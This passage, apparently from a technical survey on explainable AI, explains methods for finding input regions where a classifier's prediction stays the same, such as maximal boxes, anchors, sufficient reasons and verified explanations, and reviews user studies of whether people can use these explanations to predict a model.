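The loan applicant, with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, has infinitely many maximal boxes. If the lower limit on income is a, the highest safe limit on debt is (a − 20)/2, and the box covers (100 − a)(a − 20)/10,000 of all applications. The box contains the applicant when a is between 40 and 60.

| Income at least | Debt at most | Coverage | Income can fall by | Debt can rise by |
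|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 12% | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 15% | 10 | 5 |
| 53.33 | 16.67 | 15.6% | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 60 | 20 | 16% | 0 | 10 |

The last box is the largest, but the applicant is on its edge and would leave it after any loss of income. The box in the second row is almost as large and leaves room for both features to get worse. The box in the third row gives both features the same margin, equal to the L∞ radius in the table of norms.

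Coverage measures how many other people's applications fall inside a box. The largest box therefore applies to the most people, but it may leave this applicant little room for change. For someone who expects to earn less next year, a search required to include an income of 50 would be more useful, and it would return the second box.

Finding the largest box is also computationally hard. Dandl and colleagues cite a proof by Eckstein and colleagues that finding the largest box without exceptions in a dataset is NP-hard if the features that define it are not fixed in advance, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. With nine features and only ten possible intervals for each, there are a billion candidate boxes. Users can shrink the problem by declaring some features unchangeable, which also makes the result easier to read.

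### How the search works

Dandl and colleagues first vary each feature alone, as in an individual conditional expectation curve, to find its limits. These limits form an outer box that must contain the solution. For the loan applicant, the box spans incomes from 40 to 100 and debts from 0 to 20, and it still includes some rejected applications. The researchers then take points inside the box from the training data, or draw new ones uniformly, and query the model at each. One of three older methods, which they modified, uses these points to choose the final limits.

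MaxBox starts with the outer box and cuts away exceptions. Suppose the sample includes a rejected application with an income of 50 and a debt of 18. To exclude it but keep the applicant inside the box, MaxBox must either raise the lower limit on income above 50 or reduce the upper limit on debt below 18. It explores both options, then does the same for the next exception, and abandons any branch that cannot produce a larger box than the best found so far.

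The Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) also shrinks the outer box, but without exploring alternatives. In each round, it removes a slice containing about 5% of the points from one edge, choosing the slice whose removal raises precision most. When no exceptions remain, it tries to add slices back. With a very dense sample of loan applications, PRIM would remove seven slices from the low-income side and one from the high-debt side. The final box would require an income of at least 58.1 and a debt of at most 19, and would cover 15.9% of applications. PRIM breaks ties at random, so repeated runs can produce different boxes.

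*MAIRE* (Sharma and colleagues, 2020) grows a small box around the input. Like an anchor, the box is meant to maximise coverage while keeping precision above a chosen threshold, but its limits are not restricted to fixed cut points. Coverage and precision are calculated by counting points, so they jump whenever a limit passes a point and have no useful slope. MAIRE replaces them with smooth approximations and follows the slopes of these to adjust the limits. Dandl and colleagues raised the precision threshold from 0.95 to 1 and kept the largest box without exceptions found during the search.

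An optional last step corrects the box's limits using newly drawn points. It first cuts off parts of the box where the model gives unacceptable predictions, starting with the parts that have the most of them for their size. It then tries to extend the box in steps of a tenth of a feature's range, and later a twentieth, and keeps an extension only if none of the new points in it gets an unacceptable prediction.

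### The benchmark

Dandl and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with 315 to 1,473 records and 7 to 18 features. For each dataset they trained four models: a simple model whose acceptable region was a box, a linear or logistic model, a neural network with one hidden layer, and a random forest. They explained five inputs per dataset. They used Anchors as the baseline, setting its required precision to 1 and dividing each numerical feature into 20 quantile bins.

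The table shows the results when the methods used training data, before and after the correction step. A query is one call to the model. The last four columns give the share of boxes that were maximal, judged first on the training data and then on 1,000 fresh points.

| Method | Queries, before | Queries, after | Training data, before | Training data, after | Fresh points, before | Fresh points, after |
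|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 184 | 55,769 | 60% | 42% | 6% | 41% |
| PRIM | 184 | 46,070 | 42% | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| MAIRE | 184 | 68,126 | 18% | 41% | 4% | 41% |
| Anchors | 26,402 | 94,448 | 27% | 42% | 16% | 40% |

Before correction, the three box methods needed an average of 184 queries, compared with 26,402 for anchors, because they query each data point once while the anchor search keeps drawing new samples for competing rules. The 184 figure is the average number of usable data points, so it seems to leave out the queries that set the outer box. The box methods also had higher precision and coverage than anchors.

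MaxBox had the highest precision, while PRIM's boxes covered the most but included more unacceptable predictions. No method was clearly best at finding maximal boxes. The share of MaxBox's boxes that were maximal fell from 60% on the training data to 6% on fresh points, probably because the training data were too sparse to show where the boundary was, so the boxes stopped well short of it. PRIM's higher share on fresh points may be misleading because the definition, read literally, counts a box as maximal if it already contains an unacceptable prediction, since any larger box would contain it too.

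The correction step improved precision and coverage for all the methods and nearly removed the differences between them. It added about 57,000 queries on average, and about 60% of the corrected boxes were still not maximal on fresh points. The theorems about which features matter apply only to boxes that are exactly maximal or have no exceptions, so they may not apply to a box found by search.

The benchmark only partly measures prediction stability. For the two datasets with two classes, a prediction was acceptable if the class stayed the same. For the other four, which had more classes or a numerical target, the prediction had to stay within one standard deviation of the original output. Meeting that limit doesn't establish whether a class stayed the same, because a class can stay the same after a larger change in output and may switch after a smaller one.

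### Why samples cannot prove a box safe

Suppose a search returned an income of at least 58 and a debt of at most 20 for the loan applicant. This box is slightly too wide, because someone with an income of 58 and a debt of 20 scores 18. The points where the decision changes fill a triangle that makes up 1/840 of the box, so a test with 1,000 random points would miss them all 30% of the time.

Random sampling is more likely to miss exceptions when a box has more features. If each feature has one harmful direction, the box is least safe in the corner where all the features are at their worst limits. With 20 features, the region where each one is in the worst tenth of its range is only 1/10²⁰ of the box's volume, so a random sample will almost never reach it. A precision of 1 in a benchmark therefore means only that the test points included no exceptions.

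The loan model's score is lowest at the lowest income and highest debt, so checking that corner proves, without sampling, that the decision holds throughout the box. The same check works for any model if the user knows which direction is harmful for each feature. A neural network's decision may change anywhere in the box, and then only a proof can establish the guarantee called for in Liao and Varshney's table.

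### Sufficient reasons

The proof-based approach starts with a list of features rather than a box. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set S of features that guarantees the class as long as they keep their present values:

if x′_i = x_i for every feature i in S, then f(x′) = f(x), for every possible input x′.

The set must also be minimal, so removing any feature from it would end the guarantee. A sufficient reason has to hold for all values of the other features, whereas a pertinent positive only has to hold when they are at their baselines. It also allows no exceptions, unlike an anchor.

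The usual algorithm works like the repair of faulty anchors. It goes through the features one at a time and frees each one only if a solver, a program that solves logical or numerical constraints, can prove that the class stays the same. This takes one query per feature and again needs full access to the model.

An input can have several sufficient reasons, as *Slice and Explain* (2026) notes. Suppose a rejected applicant has an income of 10 and a debt of 45. Their score would be at most 10 if they had no debt, and also at most 10 if they kept the debt but had the maximum income of 100. So "income is 10" and "debt is 45" are each sufficient reasons. The algorithm returns "debt is 45" if it tries to free income first, and "income is 10" if it tries to free debt first.

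For the approved applicant, the only sufficient reason consists of both features, which does not show how far either can move. Both are needed partly because the guarantee must hold for every possible input. If no applicant could have a debt above 30% of their income, and the solver were given this constraint, an income of 60 would be a sufficient reason on its own.

### Widening a sufficient reason into ranges

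In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) turn the fixed values of a sufficient reason into ranges, one feature at a time. For a categorical feature, their method tries adding each other value and keeps those for which the solver can still prove the class. For a numerical feature, it moves the upper limit outwards in small steps until the proof fails, then does the same for the lower limit. The result, which they call an inflated explanation, is a hyperbox within which the class is proven to stay the same. Features outside the sufficient reason keep their full range.

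One of their examples is a model that grades students. The final score is the larger of two marks out of 10: a research project, and a combination of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score from 7 to just under 9 earns a B. A student who gets 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project earns a B. The quiz and project marks together are a sufficient reason for that grade. The project mark guarantees a final score of at least 8, and with a 5 in the quiz, even full marks in the exam and homework would bring the combined mark to only 8.5. Widening the quiz and project marks in steps of 0.2 gives ranges of 0 to 6.6 for the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project. The exact upper limit for the quiz is just under 6.67, so steps of 0.2 miss a little of the range.

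The order of the features matters again. For the approved loan applicant, widening income first gives a range of 40 to 100, but debt then cannot rise above 10. Widening debt first gives a range of 0 to 20, but income then cannot fall below 60. Both boxes are maximal, but the second is the largest.

Widening a short sufficient reason can also produce a small box. The rejected applicant's two reasons widen to "income below 20" and "debt above 40", which each cover 20% of applications. A box that restricts both features, with an income of at most 60 and a debt above 20, guarantees rejection for 36% of applications, so it suits a reader who wants the widest rule rather than the shortest.

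Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets with 4 to 64 features. A tree compares each feature with a finite number of thresholds, so the program only has to check the intervals between them. On a laptop, widening took 7.1 seconds on average, with most datasets taking less than five seconds and the slowest taking 144. The program widened at least some features on all but three datasets, where the features probably had only two values and so could not be widened.

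These explanations can still be long. The average sufficient reason contained 12.3 of 21 features for German credit and 34.8 of 64 for another dataset. For the lending data it contained only 2.2 of 9, which fits the earlier finding that few anchors on these data had exceptions.

### Replacing small steps with optimisation

Smaller steps find the limit more precisely but need more queries. With the loan applicant's debt fixed at 10, steps of 1 need 21 queries to find the lower income limit of 40. Steps of 7 need only three, but they stop at 46 because the next step, to 39, fails. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) avoids steps altogether. Its first method, Onestep, uses an optimiser to find the highest income below 60 at which the bank could reject the applicant, and sets the limit just above it.

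Their second method, Twostep, prevents the first feature from taking all the room. It finds the limits as before but at first keeps only part of each range, then extends all the ranges as far as possible in a second pass. If it keeps half, it first reduces the loan applicant's income range from 40–100 to 50–80. Debt can then rise to 15, but Twostep keeps only the range up to 12.5. In the second pass, income can fall to 45, while the maximum debt stays at 12.5. This box covers 13.75% of applications, compared with 12% for Onestep, and leaves some room for both income and debt to get worse.

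Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and neural networks with one hidden layer as wide as the input. For some of the networks, the table shows how many of the dataset's records each explanation covered on average. Twostep kept a quarter of each range in its first pass.

| Dataset | Features | Records | Covered, Onestep | Covered, Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
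| Blood donation | 4 | 748 | 149.6 | 157.8 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Radar signals (Ionosphere) | 34 | 351 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in coverage of up to 72.6%, comes from the glass data, where it amounts to about one extra record. The decision provably stays the same within each box, which may still leave an individual some room to change their feature values. But for networks with 13 or more features, the average box covered almost nothing except the input it explained.

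Twostep does not always do better than Onestep. With the linear classifier on a dataset about students' knowledge, it covered fewer records for 89 inputs and more for 60. It also takes longer, needing up to 4.95 seconds per explanation for the networks, compared with 0.14 to 1.94 seconds for Onestep. The researchers did not run the older method of small steps because they regarded Onestep as an improved version of it. Izza and colleagues had already suggested binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query and would remove much of the trade-off.

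### Proofs for larger neural networks

How long each proof takes depends on the model. For a linear classifier, a solver can resolve every query in polynomial time, so the time grows manageably with the number of features. For neural networks, the queries are NP-hard, and finding a sufficient reason for an image may require hundreds of them.

Several recent methods try to avoid the slow queries. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses interval arithmetic to identify features that an explanation can leave out. The resulting limits are loose, as they were for the small loan network. If they still guarantee the class, the feature is unnecessary; otherwise the test is inconclusive. *FAME* (2026) uses tighter bounds and can remove many features from an explanation at once. Its explanations are always sufficient, but they may include features that an exact solver would remove.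 *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the queries by using smaller, simplified versions of the network.

For images, researchers usually limit how far the free features can move. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) let each free pixel change by up to ε and hold the pixels in the explanation fixed. The allowed inputs then form a box with zero width along each fixed pixel. The explanation depends on the choice of ε. If income and debt can each change by up to 6, the loan applicant's approval is safe, so the explanation is empty. At 8, changing both could reverse the approval, so one of them must stay fixed. Which one depends on the order in which the algorithm tries them.

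Verifiers often run out of time on large networks. Explanation methods usually hold a pixel fixed when the verifier cannot prove that freeing it keeps the classification the same, so the explanation mixes pixels that matter with pixels the verifier could not settle. De Palma and colleagues put the unsettled pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later queries, which makes the search for counterexamples easier.

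The program FaVeX saves time in three ways. It tests groups of pixels together and splits a group only when the proof fails. It reuses the case splits from one proof in the next. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the image it has found so far that comes closest to changing the decision, and alters only the pixels that have just been allowed to vary. On networks with 20 to 100 units, these changes made it up to 16 times as fast as earlier strategies.

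The next table compares the usual rule with the new one on two larger networks. CNN-3 has about 24,600 units and CNN-7 about 230,000. The averages cover ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7. For the handwritten digits, ε is on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Network, images and ε | Fixed pixels, usual rule | Time | Fixed or unsettled pixels, new rule | Of these, with a counterexample | Time |
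|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits, 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 h | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, digits, 0.25 | 452 | 4.0 h | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 h | 733 | 467 | 1.8 h |

Under the usual rule, the verifier found no counterexamples on these networks, so nobody could tell which of the fixed pixels mattered. The explanations were also large, containing 58% of the 784 pixels in a digit for CNN-7. The new rule did not make them smaller, but it identified pixels whose change could alter the class. In one image, those pixels showed a recognisable way to turn the digit into another.

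A counterexample under the new rule is weaker evidence that a feature must stay fixed than one under the usual rule, because it can also involve changes to unsettled features. In a small example with nine features, the verifier proved under the usual rule that one feature could vary without changing the decision. Under the new rule, it found a counterexample for that feature because an unsettled feature could also vary.

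### Regions that are not boxes

Even the largest box for the loan applicant covers only half of the applications the bank approves, because a box cannot follow a diagonal boundary. The condition "income is at least 20 plus twice the debt" covers them all. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) look for conditions like this, which can relate several features to each other.

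Labbaf and colleagues start with a proof that the original input cannot belong to another class. They then use Craig interpolation to derive a more general condition from this proof, one that the input satisfies and that still guarantees the class. This takes a single query, whereas widening each feature's range takes many. They compared the two approaches on a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, using data on 303 patients.

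| Explanation | Features with some room | Conditions | Solver queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Sufficient reason widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The regions from interpolation usually looked larger than the interval boxes in two-dimensional projections, but each approach covered some inputs that the other missed. Results also varied with the type of interpolation, and one version returned only the original input.

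A rule with 51 conditions, many of which combine several features, is hard for a patient or doctor to use. For one type of interpolation, removing every unnecessary condition reduced the average number of conditions from 51 to 3.8 but increased the computation time from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. For a deeper network that estimates obesity levels and a larger one that recognises digits, this complete reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit per dataset.

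## Whether people can use these explanations to predict the model

An explanation can be correct and still leave a person unable to tell what the model will do. Researchers check for this with a simulation test, in which people study some of a model's predictions alongside explanations, then say what the model would predict for other inputs. The researchers compare these answers with the model's actual output.

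In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) use two versions of the test, following a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. Counterfactual simulation is close to the question "How to still be this", because people have to say which changes would keep the prediction the same.

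Suppose the loan applicant has the anchor "income is at least 50 and debt is at most 20", and a tester asks about three changes. With an income of 55 and a debt of 15, the anchor correctly predicts approval. With an income of 52 and a debt of 19, it wrongly predicts approval. With an income of 45 and a debt of 5, the bank would approve, but the anchor does not apply, so the applicant has to guess or say "I don't know". Tests differ in whether they allow "I don't know" as an answer, which affects how well anchors score.

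### The study in the anchors paper

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other, using the adult income data and the rcdv data about released prisoners. They first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for ten random test cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. They also predicted how the system that answers questions about pictures would answer 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations.

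The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident and to choose "I don't know" otherwise. In the table, precision and coverage describe the student rather than the rule. Precision is the percentage of the student's answers that were correct, and coverage is the percentage of questions the student answered.

| Task | Precision, no explanation | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Coverage, no explanation | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchors |
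|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, one explanation | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| adult, two explanations | 54.8 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| rcdv, one explanation | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| rcdv, two explanations | 83.1 | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
| first picture | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| second picture | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

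Students with anchors were much more precise than students with LIME in four of the six comparisons and slightly less precise in the other two. They were also faster in every comparison. On the adult data, they took 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation and 29.8 seconds with no explanation. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

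But students with anchors answered fewer questions. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the approximate share of all questions that students answered correctly, and that share was higher with LIME in all six comparisons. After one explanation on the adult data, it was 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors. However, students with LIME also got about 28% of the questions wrong, while those with anchors got none wrong. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong answer would be harmful and "I don't know" is acceptable, as might be the case for an applicant who can ask the bank before taking on more debt.

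Only about 13 students used each method on each dataset, so the precision of 97.8% after one anchor on the rcdv data comes from roughly 32 answers. Precision with LIME on the same data fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation, which suggests that chance had a large effect.

*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 commentary, argues that anchors might help because people can reason directly from an if-then rule, in which the prediction follows if the conditions are true. Applying LIME requires them to add up weights, which many of the students found harder. But the ease of applying a rule could also mislead people about its exceptions.

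### Hase and Bansal's stricter test

Hase and Bansal tested LIME, anchors, a prototype method, a decision boundary method and a combination of all four on short film reviews and the adult income data. The prototype method compares an input with a similar example the model has learned. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that ends in a different prediction.

The researchers trained 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. After excluding three people and testing ten others a second time, they had 39 tests with 2,166 responses. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for altered inputs before and after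 seeing explanations of its predictions for the original inputs. Half of the alterations left the model's prediction unchanged.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The two columns for data type and the two for test type divide the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | New inputs | Altered inputs |
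|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, those for LIME on the income data and for the prototype method on altered inputs. If no method had any effect, about one result in 20 would still be significant by chance.

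For anchors on altered inputs, the interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 13.6, so the study leaves open both a substantial benefit and no benefit. It doesn't establish that LIME is better than anchors on the income data, because the gap of about 6 points is well within the uncertainty.

An anchor gives people no reason to expect either class when the altered input no longer contains it, as happened with one film review. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and the anchor was that single word. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words, and the model classified it as negative. The other methods did no better on this example, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people had seen explanations.

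### Why the two studies differ

The largest difference is probably that Hase and Bansal made people answer every question. Suppose someone knows only the loan applicant's anchor and is asked to predict the bank's decision for random applications. The anchor covers 20% of them and is right for 97.5% of those. If the person says "I don't know" to the rest, their precision is 97.5%. If they have to answer and toss a coin for the rest, it falls to 59.5%. Hase and Bansal required answers so that the scores would not favour very narrow explanations, but this also removes the main advantage of anchors, that people can tell when a rule applies.

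Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was right and wrong equally often. Otherwise, a person could do well by guessing the true answer, such as whether someone really earns more than $50,000, without understanding the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used random test cases, so some of their students' correct answers could have come from general knowledge. Their students also always did the round without explanations first, and on different cases, so practice or easier questions may have contributed to the improvement. Hase and Bansal used the same inputs before and after people saw the explanations.

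Memory may also have mattered. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people saw 16 explained examples but could not look at them while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they learned. On the income and prisoner data, Ribeiro and colleagues' students had only one or two explanations to apply. Finally, some of the clearest gains in 2018 came from questions about pictures, which Hase and Bansal did not test.

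### Later tests of rules

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) tests almost directly whether people can tell when a prediction will stay the same. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph, the label predicted by the image classifier YOLOv8, and an explanation. They then predicted whether the classifier would give the same label to new images. The explanation was either an anchor made of recognisable concepts or a score for each concept's importance. The researchers report that anchors were more effective, which agrees with the 2018 result. Because the test compared two kinds of explanation, it does not measure how much anchors improve on no explanation.

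A larger study, using a different kind of test, found the opposite ranking. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 438 people, mostly non-experts, a loan model's decisions. Each person saw one of six kinds of display. Average comprehension was lowest for anchors (23.0) and highest for LIME (41.2). Ceteris-paribus profiles, which are similar to individual conditional expectation curves, scored 23.9.

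Little of this score measures prediction stability. People had to say whether the model would approve the applicant shown, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the decision in each direction. The questions about features account for 33.5 of LIME's 41.2 points, and LIME displays those answers directly. Nobody had to predict how changing the applicant's details would affect the decision, which is what anchors and ceteris-paribus profiles are meant to show.

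The study also measured trust and perceived bias. The model was more likely to recommend loans to men than to women. People who saw anchors or ceteris-paribus profiles noticed less bias than those who saw the other displays, and trusted the model more. Across all the displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed more bias, so higher trust does not show that an explanation has worked.

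People also disagree about whether rules are easy to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), another study of loan decisions, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 called them hard to understand, mentioning that the explanations gave no reasoning for the rules.

### "Even if" explanations

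A semi-factual for the loan applicant could be "Even if your debt rose to 20, we would still approve your application." *Even if Explanations* (2023), a survey by Aryal and Keane, describes psychological experiments on such statements. In one scenario, a man has an allergic reaction after eating an ice-cream sundae. People who read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen a banana split tended to think of other choices that would have made no difference, while those who read that he would have been fine if only he had not chosen the sundae tended to think of choices that would have prevented the reaction.

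"Even if" statements can also weaken people's belief that a factor caused an outcome. This is helpful when the factor is unimportant, but it could mislead the loan applicant. If told that a debt of 20 would be safe, the applicant might conclude that debt matters little, even though any further increase would lead to rejection. The bank could avoid this by saying that 20 is the limit if income stays at 60.

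In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, Kenny and Huang (2023) compared semi-factuals with counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the decision. People found semi-factuals more useful for accepted loans and counterfactuals more useful for rejected ones. This makes sense because an accepted applicant may want to know whether they could borrow more, while a rejected one needs to know how to get approved.

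Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, tested whether people also want a reason. They showed 15 people 32 loan scenarios, each with two explanations, and asked which would be more useful to the customer. One was a plain semi-factual, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", and the other added that the customer had a fair credit score. People chose the longer version in 69% of the scenarios where the loan was accepted and 80% of those where it was rejected.

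In a second experiment, another 15 people compared plain semi-factuals that the researchers' algorithm had rated as good or bad. The good ones changed the feature more. People chose them in 69% of the accepted cases and 81% of the rejected ones.

The preferences are statistically significant, but the tests appear to treat a person's 32 choices as independent of each other. Fifteen people are too few to show how widely others share these preferences. People may also prefer any explanation that includes a reason, even a wrong one.

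Neither experiment measured trust, perceived fairness or people's ability to predict the model. Aryal and Keane knew of only one earlier user test of semi-factuals in explainable AI, by Kenny and Huang, and described it as a study of preferences. So there is little evidence that semi-factuals help people understand a model, make them trust it more or make its decisions seem fairer.

### Feature ranges and contrastive explanations

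In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that give a range for each feature by asking 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model. One group saw no explanations, another saw scores for the importance of each feature, and a third saw a single altered house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The fourth group saw ranges of feature values that would lower the model's valuation by the same amount. The study is only indirect evidence about hyperboxes, because these ranges show where the prediction would change, whereas a hyperbox shows where it would stay the same.

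Each person completed three tasks:

1. They estimated the true prices of 20 houses after seeing the model's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. People with ranges were significantly more accurate than people without explanations.
2. They estimated the model's predictions for 20 more houses before seeing them. The groups did not differ significantly.
3. For each of 30 houses, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. People with ranges relied on the model significantly more often than people without explanations, but only when they could see all the features.

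Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior to the other explanations, but only the comparison with no explanation was significant. The second task, the simulation test, gave no evidence that ranges help people predict the model. The ranges may have helped people use a prediction they were shown without teaching them how the model works.

Röber and colleagues also discuss a 2020 study by Lucic and colleagues in which people saw ranges of feature values that would make a prediction reliable. Participants were about 81% accurate on the tasks, but the study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

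None of these studies tests the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) on its own. Specialists found CEM's explanations reasonable in the evaluations described earlier, but those evaluations do not show that anyone could use the explanations to predict a model. The closest evidence concerns counterfactuals, which resemble CEM's pertinent negatives. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactuals may have made people worse at predicting the system than no explanation at all. The researchers suggest that counterfactuals draw attention to the features a person can change and away from the rest. The loan applicant's pertinent negative could have this effect because it mentions only debt.

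Nothing in these experiments closely resembles pertinent positives. A useful test would show people "income 20, no debt" and ask whether the bank would approve an income of 20 with a debt of 10. Anyone who ignored the baseline would probably say yes, which is wrong.

### Predicting a model and making a decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, argue that results from simulation tests may not carry over to real decisions. They ran two experiments with the same 24 pictures of meals. In one, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI system would say that fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients. In the other, 102 people judged for themselves whether fat exceeded that share, most of them with the system's recommendation. The system was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either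 four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

People predicted the system's output with 64% accuracy whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the similar meals. When they made their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the system's recommendation was wrong, they made the right decision 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. The prediction test therefore did not reveal which explanation better helped people notice errors, and most people preferred the less helpful one when making their own decisions.

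Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because a simulation test forces people to study the explanation, while a person making a decision can ignore it. When they asked 11 other people to think aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simulation test. Talking through their reasoning probably made them pay more attention.

The objection is strongest against studies that measure only preferences, including those on semi-factuals. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether it would help them. The objection is weaker against a well-designed simulation test. In the meal experiment, people saw the explanation and the true fat content for the same picture whose classification they had to predict. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoided this overlap by using different inputs for the explanations and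 the questions.

The objection also assumes that the user's real task is to make their own decision, such as a doctor's diagnosis, with the model as an adviser. But a loan applicant considering a car loan needs to predict whether the bank's model would still approve their application with the extra debt, whether or not they agree with its decision. A developer checking how a model handles small input errors also needs to predict its output. A simulation test measures the ability these users need, even though the designer interviews recorded few users asking such questions.

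A test should resemble the situation of the people who use the explanations. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test comes closest, but many of its altered film reviews contained wording that no real reviewer would use. A loan applicant needs to predict the effect of plausible changes, such as a pay cut or a new debt. The applicant can also keep the explanation at hand and ask the bank when unsure. A better test would use realistic changes, let people consult the explanation, and allow them to answer "I don't know", recording how often they do.
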